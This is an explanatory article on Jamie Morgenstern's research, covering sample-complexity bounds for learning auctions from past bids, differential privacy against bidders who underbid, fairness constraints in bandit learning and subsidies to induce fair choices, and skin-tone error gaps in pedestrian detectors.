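# Jamie Morgenstern's research on learning theory, economics and fairness

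## Who Jamie Morgenstern is and what the research asks

Jamie Morgenstern is an American computer scientist who works on fairness in machine learning and on algorithmic game theory, the study of computation among people who each pursue their own interest. Morgenstern earned degrees in computer science and mathematics at the University of Chicago in 2010 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015, under the learning theorist Avrim Blum, with the thesis *Market Algorithms: Incentives, Learning, and Privacy*. Morgenstern then spent two years at the University of Pennsylvania as a Warren Fellow of Computer Science and Economics, working with Michael Kearns, Aaron Roth and Rakesh Vohra. According to Morgenstern's *Curriculum Vitae*, an assistant professorship at the Georgia Institute of Technology began in January 2018. The Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science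 school, announced Morgenstern's move there in 2019. Morgenstern is now an associate professor at the school. Its theory group lists an October 2026 preprint by Morgenstern and three co-authors on CS Theory @ UW.

On a personal homepage, Morgenstern describes the subject as both the effect of machine learning on society and "the impact of social behavior on ML's guarantees". The first raises the question of how to ensure that models do not worsen existing inequalities, and the second, how to make machine learning robust to the behaviour of the people who generate its data. A "guarantee" in this field is a theorem that puts an upper limit on how often a learned rule will err, given a certain amount and kind of data. Both questions start from the assumptions of such theorems, so it helps to see one first.

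### Learning a rule from a sample

Suppose a lender has records of past borrowers, with each person's income and debts and a note of whether the loan came back. Machine learning here means searching a large set of candidate rules for one that fits the records well, in the hope that it will also predict what new applicants do. What the lender cares about is the rule's risk, the average error, or loss, that it causes for a given population. Write f(x) for the rule's prediction about a person with features x, y for what that person actually does, and ℓ for the loss when the two differ. The risk is then

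R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where E stands for the average over the whole population. If a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the risk is simply the share of people for whom the rule is wrong. The lender cannot compute it, since that would take everyone's outcome, future applicants included. The lender can only compute the average loss on the records in hand.

The two figures can differ greatly. If a thousand rules each guess the outcomes of ten past loans by tossing a coin, any particular rule has 1 chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one of them does so is about 62%. A lender who adopts that rule will do no better than chance on future loans, despite its perfect record on past ones. Choosing a rule because it matches accidents of the sample is called overfitting. In Georgia Tech's *Jamie Morgenstern Wants to Bring Fairness to Machine Learning*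 (2018), Morgenstern describes the problem as one of not "over-tailoring" to limited data "while still learning". The second condition is necessary because a lender who considers only one rule avoids overfitting but learns nothing from the data.

How much data is enough? For a single rule, fixed before anyone looks at the records, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to stray. The probability that the error rate on m independent records differs from the risk by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With K candidate rules, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most K times as large. Setting 2Ke^(−2mε²) equal to δ, the failure probability that the lender will tolerate, and solving for m gives

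m = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

For a thousand rules, a margin of five percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, that comes to about 2,120 records. The rule that performs best on those records is then at most ten points worse on new cases than the best of the thousand, because the records may overstate its performance by up to five points and understate the other rule's by as much. A million rules would require only about 3,500 records, since the requirement grows with the logarithm of K, the number of rules. Halving the margin quadruples the number of records required.

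The formula is an upper limit on the sample complexity, meaning the number of data points it takes to learn a rule that performs nearly as well on new cases as the best rule available. (Counting rules is no help when the candidates form a continuum, as prices do, and the auction papers need a subtler measure.)

The calculation assumes that the records are independent draws from the same population the rule will later be applied to. This can become false when people react to the rule, which is why Morgenstern is concerned with robustness. The bound also applies only to the average error over the population, so it holds even if all the errors fall on the same few people, and the lender couldn't tell from the bound that this was happening.

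### Known distributions and worst cases

Economic theory has often left out the limits on what people know. According to Georgia Tech, economists tend to assume a perfect distribution of data and rational behavior, while computer scientists plan for the worst case and assume that people have only historical data about their surroundings. This describes theorists better than the discipline as a whole, since many economists estimate distributions from data. But the difference in method is real, and a small pricing problem illustrates it.

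A seller has one item and one buyer, who will accept any price up to some private value. If the seller knows that values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, a price of p dollars leads to a sale with probability (100 − p)/100 and brings in p(100 − p)/100 on average. That is highest at p = 50, where the seller can expect $25. If the seller knows nothing about the buyer, any positive price might be just above the buyer's value, so no price guarantees any revenue. Economists can therefore calculate the best price exactly, but the answer is only as good as the distribution they assume. A worst-case analysis avoids that assumption, but here it doesn't help the seller choose a price.

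"Neither is perfect, but both are useful models in different settings," Morgenstern told Georgia Tech. Machine learning offers an approach between the two. It keeps the economist's idea that buyers come from some distribution but doesn't assume that the distribution is known. The seller treats every possible price as a candidate rule, tests each against a record of past buyers, and uses learning theory to determine how long the record has to be.

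### People who respond to the rules

That record may come from people who have a reason to distort it. A buyer who expects their answer to set the price, for example, has a reason to understate what the item is worth. Such a buyer is a strategic agent, meaning a person or firm that knows roughly how a system responds and chooses its behaviour to get a better result from it. Bidders are the standard example, but loan applicants can also be strategic agents, for instance if they open or close accounts shortly before applying because they have heard that it raises a score. How much this harms the lender depends on whether the behaviour changes the chance of repayment or only the information on the application. Paying off an old debt may well change both.

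Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules, such as those of an auction, so that self-interested participants produce a good result. Its standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at $100 and the highest bid from anyone else is h.

- If h is below $100, a bid of $100 wins at price h, for a gain of 100 − h. Any other bid above h has exactly the same result, and a bid below h throws the gain away.
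- If h is above $100, a bid of $100 loses and costs nothing. A bid high enough to win would mean paying more than the item is worth.

So bidding $100 is a best choice whatever the rivals do. An auction is truthful when bidding one's real value is always a best choice within that auction. If winners instead pay what they bid, an honest bid gains nothing even when it wins, so bidders offer less than their real value, and the seller's records understate what people would have paid.

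If the seller uses this week's bids to set next week's minimum price, a bidder who plans to come back may do better by bidding low now, even in a second-price auction. Learning from the bids then removes the incentive to bid truthfully that made them trustworthy. The Allen School describes a project on this problem, in which Morgenstern and collaborators looked for ways to raise revenue using past bids that bidders may have distorted. Morgenstern's interest in imperfect market data dates back at least to the doctoral years. A Simons Foundation profile from that time, *Jamie Morgenstern, B.S.*, says Morgenstern was developing methods for working out bidders' preferences from the final outcomes of auctions alone.

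### What an average hides

Now leave strategy aside and grant the lender an honest sample of any size. Suppose that 90% of people face a 5% error rate and the other 10% face a 30% error rate. The risk is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.5% + 3% = 7.5%.

The smaller group experiences errors six times as often as the larger one, but someone who sees only the 7.5% average might conclude that the system works tolerably well for everybody. Training can also widen the gap. An alternative rule might have an error rate of 4% for the larger group and 38% for the smaller. Its average is 7.4%, so a procedure that minimises average error will choose it, even though the error rate rises by eight points for a tenth of the population and falls by only one point for the rest.

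Estimates for small groups are also less precise because they rest on fewer records. The 2,120 records in the earlier calculation give the average to within five points, but if a tenth of them come from the smaller group, that group has only 212, and the same formula gives a margin of about 16 points. The lender might then be unable to tell how large the gap is. Collecting more records from the group would solve that problem, but it would help less with a trade-off between the groups if no rule on the list serves both well.

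Morgenstern calls uneven performance across demographic groups "predictive inequity". The Allen School's examples include the discounts and news articles people see online, and object detectors for road scenes. In tests by Morgenstern and colleagues, the detectors performed worse on pedestrians with darker skin.

A model with equal error rates across groups can still be unfair. Georgia Tech's profile gives the example of a population that historically had better access to mortgages. An algorithm can learn that pattern and repeat it in future decisions. It could predict past approvals equally well for every group and still continue the old exclusion, because past approvals were the wrong thing to predict. Attention to sample complexity will not reveal this problem, which is a reason to examine the whole process, from gathering and cleaning the data to using the model, as the profile recommends.

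Morgenstern's doctoral work already dealt with the tension between a total and its distribution. It studied how to divide a cake whose parts appeal differently to different people. A division is equitable if everyone puts the same value on their own piece, and envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's. According to the Simons Foundation's summary, Morgenstern and co-authors showed that some envy-free division always achieves at least as much total value as the best equitable one. Two reasonable meanings of "fair" can therefore lead to different total values, and the same problem arises in the later work on learning, with error rates instead of cake.

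### When a system changes its own data

A distribution shift is a change in the population between a model's training and its use. For example, a recession, which the lender's model does not cause, can make borrowers default more often. An endogenous distribution shift is a change in the data that the learning system itself causes, through people's reactions to it. This happens when applicants rearrange their accounts to improve their credit scores, or when customers give up and leave.

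A failing system can look better when users leave. If the service with the 7.5% average has 100 users and half of the smaller group quits, 95 people remain, 90 with a 5% error rate and five with a 30% error rate. The average error falls to about 6.3%, although the model is no better for anyone. If the operator now retrains on the remaining users, the smaller group makes up about 5% of the data instead of 10%, so a procedure that minimises the average error gives it even less weight. Collecting more data from the remaining users would not help, because the people who left would still be missing. Conversely, a service that works well for a group may attract more of its members, whose data may then improve the model further.

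In this example Morgenstern's two questions are hard to separate, because people's behaviour invalidates the guarantee and the people the system served worst drop out of the figures.

### The order of the work

The work on auctions came first, with papers from 2015 onward by Morgenstern and the Stanford computer scientist Tim Roughgarden on learning from data. One studied t-level auctions, which sort each bidder's possible bids into at most t levels. Work on fairness soon followed, and in 2016 Morgenstern gave talks on simple auctions at Cornell in April and on fairness in learning at Microsoft Research in June. A paper on fairness in bandit problems, which involve choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs one learns only by trying them, appeared the same year. The work on how users and their data change in response to a system dates from 2022 onward. It includes participation dynamics,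 the way groups of users move between services over time according to how well each service works for them.

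## Learning auctions from past bids, from 2015 onward

In 1981 the economist Roger Myerson worked out how to earn the highest average revenue from selling one item, for a seller who knows the distribution of each bidder's value. The seller converts each bid v into a "virtual value",

φᵢ(v) = v − (1 − Fᵢ(v)) / fᵢ(v),

where Fᵢ(v) is the probability that bidder i's value is at most v, and fᵢ(v) is the density of the distribution at v. The bidder with the highest virtual value wins, unless all of them are negative, in which case the seller keeps the item. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

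For values spread evenly between $0 and $100, the virtual value is 2v − 100. It reaches zero at $50, the best price in the one-buyer example. With several bidders, the highest bid doesn't always win. Suppose a rival's values are spread evenly between $0 and $60, so the rival's virtual value is 2v − 60. The rival's bid of $55 then has a virtual value of 50 and beats a bid of $70 from the stronger bidder, whose virtual value is only 40. The stronger bidder must bid at least $75 to win, and then pays $75, where a second-price auction would charge $55. The seller sometimes loses a sale to the stronger bidder but charges that bidder more when the sale goes through.

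All this depends on knowing F and f exactly. Morgenstern and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Near-Optimal Auctions*, asked how much past data a seller would need in place of that knowledge. In their model, each sample contains one value for each of n bidders, and every value lies between 1 and H. The seller chooses a class of truthful auctions, then picks the auction in that class with the highest average revenue on the samples.

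A seller who uses past bids to choose an auction from a class can lose revenue in two ways. Representation error is the revenue gap between the optimal auction and the best auction in the class. Learning error is the further loss from choosing with limited data. A richer class reduces representation error but makes overfitting easier.

### Pseudo-dimension

For prices, pseudo-dimension replaces the number of candidate rules. It measures how rich a class of real-valued rules is. A class of auctions "shatters" a set of samples if each sample can be assigned a revenue target so that, for every subset, some auction in the class reaches the targets on exactly that subset. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

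Posting a price to a single buyer is a simple example. Suppose one past buyer has a value of 6 and a revenue target of 2, and another has a value of 10 and a target of 5. A price of 1 misses both targets, 3 reaches only the first, 5.5 reaches both, and 8 reaches only the second because the first buyer won't pay that much. Prices can therefore shatter two samples, but not three. The prices that reach any one target form an interval, and three intervals produce at most six patterns of hits and misses, while shattering requires eight. The pseudo-dimension is therefore 2, even though there are infinitely many prices.

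A standard theorem turns this number into a sample size. For a class with pseudo-dimension d,

m = O((H/ε)² (d ln(H/ε) + ln(1/δ)))

samples bring the average revenue on the data within ε of the true expected revenue for every auction in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The O means "at most a constant multiple of". This resembles the formula for a finite list of rules, with d ln(H/ε) in place of the logarithm of the number of rules. The factor H² appears because one sale can bring in as much as H.

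### The t-level auction

Morgenstern and Roughgarden needed a class that comes close to Myerson's auction but has a modest pseudo-dimension. Their t-level auction works as follows.

1. The seller fixes t thresholds for each bidder, in increasing order and numbered from 0 to t − 1.
2. A bidder's level is the number of the highest threshold that the bid reaches. A bid below all the thresholds has level −1 and cannot win.
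3. The bidder at the highest level wins. An order of priority, fixed in advance, settles ties.
4. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which is always one of the winner's own thresholds.

Suppose bidder 1 has thresholds 2 and 6, bidder 2 has thresholds 3 and 5, and their values are 7 and 4. Both bid their values, since the auction is truthful for the same reason as a second-price auction. Bidder 1 reaches the threshold of 6 and is at level 1. Bidder 2 reaches 3 but not 5 and is at level 0, so bidder 1 wins. If ties favour bidder 1, a bid of 2 would have won by tying at level 0, so bidder 1 pays 2. If ties favour bidder 2, bidder 1 has to reach level 1 and pays 6. A second-price auction would have charged 4. Which thresholds earn more on average depends on the distributions, so the seller uses the samples to choose them.

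### How many levels, and how much data

Each level can stand for a band of virtual values. Someone who knew the distributions could put a bidder's lowest threshold where the virtual value is zero, the next 1/ε or so at multiples of ε, and the rest wherever the virtual value grows by a factor of about 1 + ε. Myerson proved that expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner. The t-level auction therefore loses revenue only when two bidders fall in the same band and the tie goes to the wrong one, and the width of the band limits that loss. (The seller never has to compute these thresholds. The construction only proves that a good auction exists in the class.)

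Morgenstern and Roughgarden write in their introduction that t of order H/ε is enough to earn at least a 1 − ε share of the optimal revenue. Their theorem requires only t of order 1/ε + log₁₊ε H. Ignoring constants, this is about 58 levels for H = 100 and ε = 0.1, compared with 1,000 for H/ε.

A counting argument shows that the pseudo-dimension of the class is O(nt log(nt)). An auction in the class has nt thresholds, and m samples contain nm values. The relative order of these numbers determines who wins in each sample and which threshold the winner pays. There are at most (nm + nt)^(2nt) possible orderings. Within each ordering, moving a threshold changes only the amount owed by the winners who pay it, which adds a factor of at most m^(nt). The class therefore produces at most (nm + nt)^(3nt) patterns of hits and misses, while shattering m samples requires 2^m patterns. Because 2^m grows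 exponentially in m and the upper bound grows only polynomially, m is at most O(nt log(nt)).

Putting this d and the smaller t into the theorem gives a sufficient sample size of

m = Õ(H²n / ε³),

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of bidders, H the highest possible value, and ε the share of optimal revenue that the seller is willing to lose. Halving ε requires about eight times as much data, compared with four times in the lending example, because the seller then needs both a more precise estimate and twice as many levels. The dependence on n is unavoidable in some form, since an earlier lower bound by Richard Cole and Roughgarden implies that the data must grow at least in proportion to the number of bidders.

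### Limits of the result and later improvements

The comparison with the optimal auction assumes that bidders' values are independent. If they are correlated, for example because all the bidders have read the same appraisal, the seller can still learn the best t-level auction, but it may earn much less than the best auction of any kind. The 2015 paper also gives no efficient way to find the best thresholds, and it treats the samples as true values.

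Selling several different items is harder because Myerson's theory has no general counterpart for that case. In *Learning Simple Auctions*, Morgenstern and Roughgarden (2016) studied simple formats such as a price for each item or one price for the whole bundle. They first bounded how many different patterns of purchases such prices can produce on a sample, and then how revenue varies while the purchases stay fixed. For item prices that are the same for everyone, the pseudo-dimension grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Setting separate prices for each bidder multiplies this by the number of bidders. More data can't remove the representation error of these formats. For one buyer whose independent item values add up, the better of item pricing and bundle pricing guarantees only a sixth of the optimal revenue. *A Sample Complexity Measure with Applications to Learning Optimal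 Auctions* (2017) later removed a logarithmic factor from the sample bounds for such pricing.

Gonczarowski and Nisan (2016) soon solved the efficiency problem for single items in *Efficient Empirical Revenue Maximization in Single-Parameter Auction Environments*. Their polynomial-time algorithm computes Myerson's auction for the sampled values and rounds it to a grid of multiples of ε. The result resembles a t-level auction with more freedom in breaking ties.

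The 2015 sample bound was far from tight. Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization*, proved that about nH/ε² samples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. With ten bidders, H = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 samples, compared with 100 million under the 2015 formula, again ignoring constants and logarithms. They trace the extra 1/ε to the learning-theory approach, in which the number of auctions to consider grows exponentially with 1/ε. Their algorithm, which is also fast, shifts the observed distribution downward to allow for sampling error and runs Myerson's auction on the result, so that a few unusually high values don't lead the seller to overprice.

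In *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization*, Jin, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed the last logarithmic dependence on 1/ε for a single buyer. They also considered sellers who, like most shops, see only whether a buyer accepts an offered price. For "regular" distributions, where the virtual value never falls as the value rises, such a seller who starts with at least one full value needs about as many observations as one who sees full values.

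All these bounds allow the worst distribution to change with the sample size. Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues instead fixed a distribution and let the data grow in *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026). If values come in discrete steps, such as whole cents, and some price attains the optimal revenue, the shortfall can shrink almost exponentially fast. So the worst-case figures may be much too pessimistic for a particular market. But if the only assumption is that the optimal revenue is finite, learning can be arbitrarily slow.

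### Why returning bidders underbid

None of these improvements helps if the recorded bids are false. *Robust Learning of Optimal Auctions* (Guo, Jordan and Zampetakis, 2021) allows an adversary to corrupt some of the samples. Even without an adversary, bidders who return have an incentive to bid falsely so that they pay less next time.

When a seller sets prices from past bids, a bidder can gain by bidding below their true value. For example, a bidder who values an item at $100 might enter ten second-price auctions in which the best rival always bids $40. After the first auction, the seller sets a minimum price for the other nine at 90% of the highest bid so far. An honest bidder gains $60 in the first auction and $10 in each of the others, or $150 in all. A bidder who offers $50 in the first auction also gains $60, but then faces a minimum of only $45 and gains $55 in each of the others,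 for a total of $555, which is $405 more than the honest bidder. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, by Deng, Lavi and colleagues, measures how far bidders can lower a learned price by changing a given number of the inputs.

Morgenstern took up this problem in 2019 with Abernethy, Cummings and two other researchers. In *Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees*, they call it "strategic overfitting". They assume that no bidder takes part in more than k of the T rounds, because earlier work had shown that a seller can do very little against a bidder who is present in every round.

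### Differential privacy as a limit on manipulation

Their main tool is differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any output. Formally, if two datasets Z and Z′ differ in one entry, an algorithm A must satisfy

P[A(Z) ∈ S] ≤ e^(εₚ) · P[A(Z′) ∈ S] + δₚ

for every set S of possible outputs. A smaller εₚ means stronger privacy, and δₚ is a small allowance for exceptions. Researchers developed the idea to protect confidential records. Here it protects the seller, because a bid that barely affects future auctions is hardly worth distorting.

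The seller keeps a running histogram of past bids for each type of bidder, with random noise added. In every round, the seller runs Myerson's auction as if the noisy histogram were the true distribution, then adds the new bids to the histogram. Only the information carried forward to later rounds is private, since bids still decide who wins the current auction.

The limit on the gain from lying follows in a few steps. The current auction is truthful, so a lie can only pay off later. A bidder has at most k rounds in which to benefit, and can gain at most H in each. Privacy changes the probability of any future sequence of auctions by a factor of at most e^(εₚ), which is less than 1 + 2εₚ when εₚ is below 1, plus an allowance of εₚ/T. If the others bid honestly, the total gain from lying is therefore at most

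kHεₚ(2 + 1/T).

With ten rounds, a maximum value of $100 and εₚ = 0.001, that is about $2, compared with $405 in the unprotected example.

The noise reduces revenue. For regular distributions and a single item, the average shortfall from the optimal auction is at most a small rounding loss plus 4Hn² · Õ(1/√T + 1/(Tεₚ)). At εₚ = 0.001, the privacy term 1/(Tεₚ) is larger than 1/√T until about a million rounds have passed, so this protection suits an advertising exchange much better than an occasional art sale.

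However, a bidder might still underbid heavily for a small future gain, such as $2. Liu, Huang and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, had dealt with this by occasionally choosing the price at random, so that an underbidder sometimes misses a bargain. Suppose the random price is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Someone who underbids by $20 then has a 20% chance of losing a purchase that would have gained them $10 on average, an expected cost of $2. If the seller does this in one auction out of ten, the expected cost falls to 20 cents, which deters the lie only if the future gain is smaller than that.

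Abernethy and colleagues use a similar punishment in a second mechanism, and also make winners and payments private so that bidders learn little about one another. They prove that this mechanism has an equilibrium in which everyone bids close to their true value. The proof assumes that the distribution of equilibrium bids changes little from one round to the next, which is hard for a seller to verify in advance. The revenue bound leaves a constant shortfall, however long the auctions continue. The published NeurIPS review of the paper (2019) described the high-level ideas as similar to those of Liu and colleagues, but the extension beyond a common minimum price as new enough.

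### Pure privacy and the 2025 experiments

In the 2019 work, δₚ is small but not zero. *Differentially Private Mechanism Design via Quantile Estimation* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which Morgenstern co-authored, achieves "pure" privacy (δₚ = 0) in polynomial time. Confidentiality is now a goal as well, since a published auction rule could reveal something about the bids used to create it.

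Their method uses quantiles, such as the values that 10% or 20% of bids fall below. The seller rounds the bids, privately estimates a fixed list of quantiles for each bidder, and builds a distribution from them. The seller then moves the top slice of that distribution to the bottom, so that it deliberately underestimates bids, and runs Myerson's auction on it. Any calculation based on a private output is also private, so this last step causes no further loss of privacy.

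With about 1/ε² samples and values of at most H, the expected revenue is within

Õ((ε + ε²/εₚ) nH)

of the optimum, and the whole procedure has a privacy parameter of 2nεₚ. As long as εₚ is at least ε, privacy adds nothing to the order of the loss. The guarantee does weaken as the number of bidders grows. A second algorithm handles values with no upper limit, provided that very high values are rare enough, at the price of a larger loss.

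For returning bidders, Yang and colleagues divide the auctions into two stages. In the first, the seller collects bids under rules that penalise lying, and lowers each bid by the largest amount it could plausibly be off by. The seller then fits one private auction and uses it for all remaining rounds, so bids in the second stage can't influence later prices. The average loss shrinks over time if bidders either discount future gains or take part in a limited number of rounds.

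The experiments used simulated values for two bidders with different distributions:

| Bidders' values | Second-price auction | Private auction | Myerson's auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normal, one lognormal | 0.152 | 0.253 | 0.326 |
| Two normal | 0.337 | 0.377 | 0.502 |
| Two lognormal | 0.116 | 0.139 | 0.213 |

The private auction earned between 12% and 67% more than the second-price auction, and between 65% and 78% of what Myerson's auction earned. These figures probably overstate its performance, because the researchers tried several settings for each pair of distributions, varying the privacy parameter among others, and reported the best result. The table therefore doesn't show how much revenue a seller would lose at a privacy level chosen beforehand. It also measures revenue on sampled values, with no bidders trying to manipulate the price.

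## Fair decisions and error gaps between groups, from 2016 onward

A lender who is still learning about applicants risks losing revenue, as a seller still learning about bidders does, but may also turn away someone who would have repaid in favour of someone who won't. *Fairness in Learning* (2016), by Joseph, Kearns, Morgenstern and one other author, examines how much worse a learner would perform if it had to avoid this from the first decision onward.

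They studied a bandit problem. In each round the lender chooses one of k options, known as arms, and sees only the payoff of that choice. An arm could be a category of applicants who look alike on paper, with a payoff between 0 and 1. Write μᵢ for the average payoff of arm i, which the lender doesn't know, and pᵢ for the probability of choosing it in a given round. The lender is fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every pair of arms:

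pᵢ > pⱼ only if μᵢ > μⱼ.

Under this definition, a worse applicant never has a higher chance than a better one, and equally good applicants always have the same chance. It sets no requirement for group totals, so a population with fewer creditworthy people may receive fewer loans.

A lender who knew the averages could satisfy this rule and lose nothing by choosing the best applicant every time. The difficulty is in learning the averages, because an ordinary bandit algorithm may favour one of two equally good applicants after the other has an unlucky start.

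### Chained confidence intervals

The algorithm in the paper keeps a confidence interval for each arm, a range that very probably contains the true average and that narrows as observations accumulate. Suppose there are four applicants:

| Applicant | Estimate | Confidence interval | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 1/3 |
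| D | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0 |

The intervals of A and B overlap, so the two may be equally good and must have the same chance of being chosen. The same is true of B and C. A and C must therefore have the same chance, even though the lender can already be confident that A is better, since A's interval starts at 0.65 and C's ends at 0.55. D's interval lies entirely below the others, so the algorithm drops D for good. It keeps choosing evenly among A, B and C until the intervals narrow enough that overlaps no longer connect all three.

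This is expensive. If the estimates are right, the lender earns 0.60 per round on average, when choosing A every time would earn 0.75. The total shortfall over T rounds is called regret, and Joseph and colleagues prove that for their algorithm it is at most

O(√(k³T ln(Tk/δ))).

Without the fairness rule, the best achievable bound is of order √(kT), so fairness multiplies the bound by about k. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the fair algorithm's guarantee with ten arms becomes informative only after about 1,000 rounds, compared with about ten for an ordinary algorithm.

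No algorithm can avoid this. The proof uses k arms whose possible averages are 1/(3k) apart, so that neighbouring arms may or may not be equal. Telling which average an arm has takes on the order of k² observations. Until then, a fair lender has to choose evenly among all k arms, so each arm is observed only about once every k rounds, and the total is about k³ rounds. The result still holds under a weaker rule that only requires equal treatment of equally good applicants.

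In the more general version of the problem, each arm is a population, and in each round the lender sees the features of one member of each. Joseph and colleagues show that how much fairness slows learning then depends on how hard the problem is in the "knows what it knows" model. In that model, a learner must either make a nearly correct prediction or answer "I don't know", and it can give that answer only a limited number of times. If repayment depends on a weighted sum of d features, the number of rounds needed for fair learning is polynomial in d. But if people repay only when they meet every condition on some unknown list, such as having a degree and no past default, the number can be exponential in d, even though the problem is easy without the fairness rule.

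### Paying other people to choose fairly

The lender above wants to be fair, but on platforms such as Airbnb or the lending site Prosper, users make the choices, even if the company wants them to be fair. In *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017), Kannan, Kearns, Morgenstern and colleagues returned to economics to study how much a "principal", such as the platform or a regulator, would have to pay these users to choose fairly. The users are short-sighted because they visit only occasionally. Each one picks the option with the highest sum of estimated payoff and subsidy, and ignores what the choice might teach later users.

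Without payment, such a user would always pick A over B, because the estimates are 0.75 and 0.60. A payment of 0.15 for choosing B makes the user indifferent, which is enough because users in the model settle ties in favour of the larger payment. Getting the user to choose C would take 0.30. A principal who can see the estimates can draw A, B or C at random and offer 0, 0.15 or 0.30, an average of 0.15 per round. The payments shrink as the estimates improve and the chain breaks up.

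Over T rounds, the total subsidy is at most Õ(√(k³T)), or Õ(d√(k³T)) when each applicant has d features and payoffs are linear in them. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles this limit, so the average subsidy per round falls towards zero.

An outside regulator might see only how often users select each option. In that case, with three or more options, perfect fairness costs an amount proportional to T. The regulator doesn't know the estimates, so the only payment sure to work is 1, the largest possible difference between them. A user will accept that payment whatever the estimates are, so the regulator learns nothing from the acceptance and has to offer 1 again in the next round.

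The regulator can pay less in two special cases. With only two options, the regulator can offer smaller payments and stop at the first refusal, which reveals the better option, for a total of about √T. With more options, a regulator who tolerates roughly k² unfair rounds can reduce the total to about √(k³T). When applicants' features change from round to round, however, either the cost or the number of unfair rounds has to grow in proportion to T.

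A regulator who wants this kind of fairness at a reasonable price therefore needs access to payoffs and applicants' features as well as selection counts. The model also assumes that users have no prejudices. A host who disliked some group of guests would require a larger payment than estimated.

### When measured merit reflects past discrimination

Both papers treat expected payoff as merit, but past discrimination may have shaped that payoff. How serious this problem is depends on where the discrimination enters.

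The same feature can mean different things in different groups. Joseph and colleagues give the example of scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, which may deserve less weight in a wealthy population that employs tutors. Their model can account for this by learning a separate relation between features and payoff for each population.

The definition of fairness can't correct payoffs that were recorded unfairly. Suppose a firm learns whom to hire from managers' ratings, and the managers rate equally good work 0.7 in one group and 0.6 in another. With enough data, the confidence intervals for the two groups stop overlapping, and the algorithm stops hiring from the second group. The definition counts this as fair because the first group's recorded payoffs are higher. Even when payoffs are accurate, if members of a group default more often because earlier lenders kept their families from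 building up savings, the definition allows a lender to prefer everyone else.

Kannan and colleagues concede the point, writing that their definition does not address inequities "outside the model" and that it is aligned with "(apparent) meritocracy". This limits what they claim but doesn't answer the objection. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had earlier proposed treating similar people similarly, using a measure of similarity designed for the task. Such a measure could allow for past disadvantage, though someone would have to decide how much. Joseph and colleagues reply that this decision contains much of the original problem.

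### Error gaps in pedestrian detection

A system that doesn't rank people can also harm them by making more mistakes about some groups than others. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) looked for such a gap in software that finds pedestrians in road scenes.

The researchers used BDD100K, a large collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. It had no labels for skin tone, so they added them using the Fitzpatrick scale, which was designed to predict how easily skin burns. They counted types 1 to 3 as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker. Three crowd workers labelled each person in the training images, and the researchers kept a label if two of the workers agreed. The researchers themselves labelled the validation images, which they used to test the detectors. They left out anyone who took up fewer than 10,000 pixels,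 because in a first trial with smaller images even the same annotator gave inconsistent answers.

A detector draws a box around each person it finds. To score a box, the researchers divided the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. A box of the right size that is a fifth of its width too far to one side scores 0.8/1.2, or 67%. That is a correct detection if the threshold is 50% and a false one if it is 75%. Average precision, which rewards finding people and penalises false detections, came out as follows for eight detectors:

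| Test | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% overlap | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% overlap | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |
| 75% overlap, partly hidden people excluded | 74.6 | 62.1 | 12.5 |

By the looser standard, the detectors did about equally well for both groups, but the boxes fitted more tightly for one group than the other. How dangerous this difference is depends on how a car uses the boxes, for example whether it judges distance from them.

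The validation images contained only 100 darker-skinned people and 387 lighter-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the darker-skinned group's score could be off by 17 points from sampling error alone, which is more than the gap itself. Confirming a gap of five points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. All eight detectors showed the gap at the stricter threshold, but they were all tested on the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than results from eight separate samples would be.

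The table shows that partly hidden pedestrians don't explain the gap. Darkness doesn't explain it either, since the gap was also there by day. At night it reversed, but that result was based on only 15 darker-skinned people. The researchers then looked at the training data, which had about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people. When they tripled the weight of darker-skinned people in training one detector, its score at the 75% threshold rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for that group and from 59.8 to 63.4 for the other. This narrowed the gap only from 6.3 points to 5.1, so Georgia Tech overstated the result when it reported that the team "was able to correct for the inequity". Georgia Tech also noted the criticism that the team hadn't tested the car industry's own models and data, which weren't public.

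Later work doesn't support a general claim that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors using the 3,513 skin-tone labels from the 2019 study's training images. The paper's first version reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people. In a revised version, with the same labels and detectors, the average difference was 0.44 points in the opposite direction and not statistically significant. Presumably the change came from how Li and colleagues ran or scored the detectors. They counted a person as found at 50% overlap between the predicted and labeled boxes. The 2019 study had also found almost no gap at that threshold, so its finding about tight boxes remains untested. Li and colleagues also found that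 detectors missed children 20.14 points more often than adults, perhaps because children look smaller in the image.

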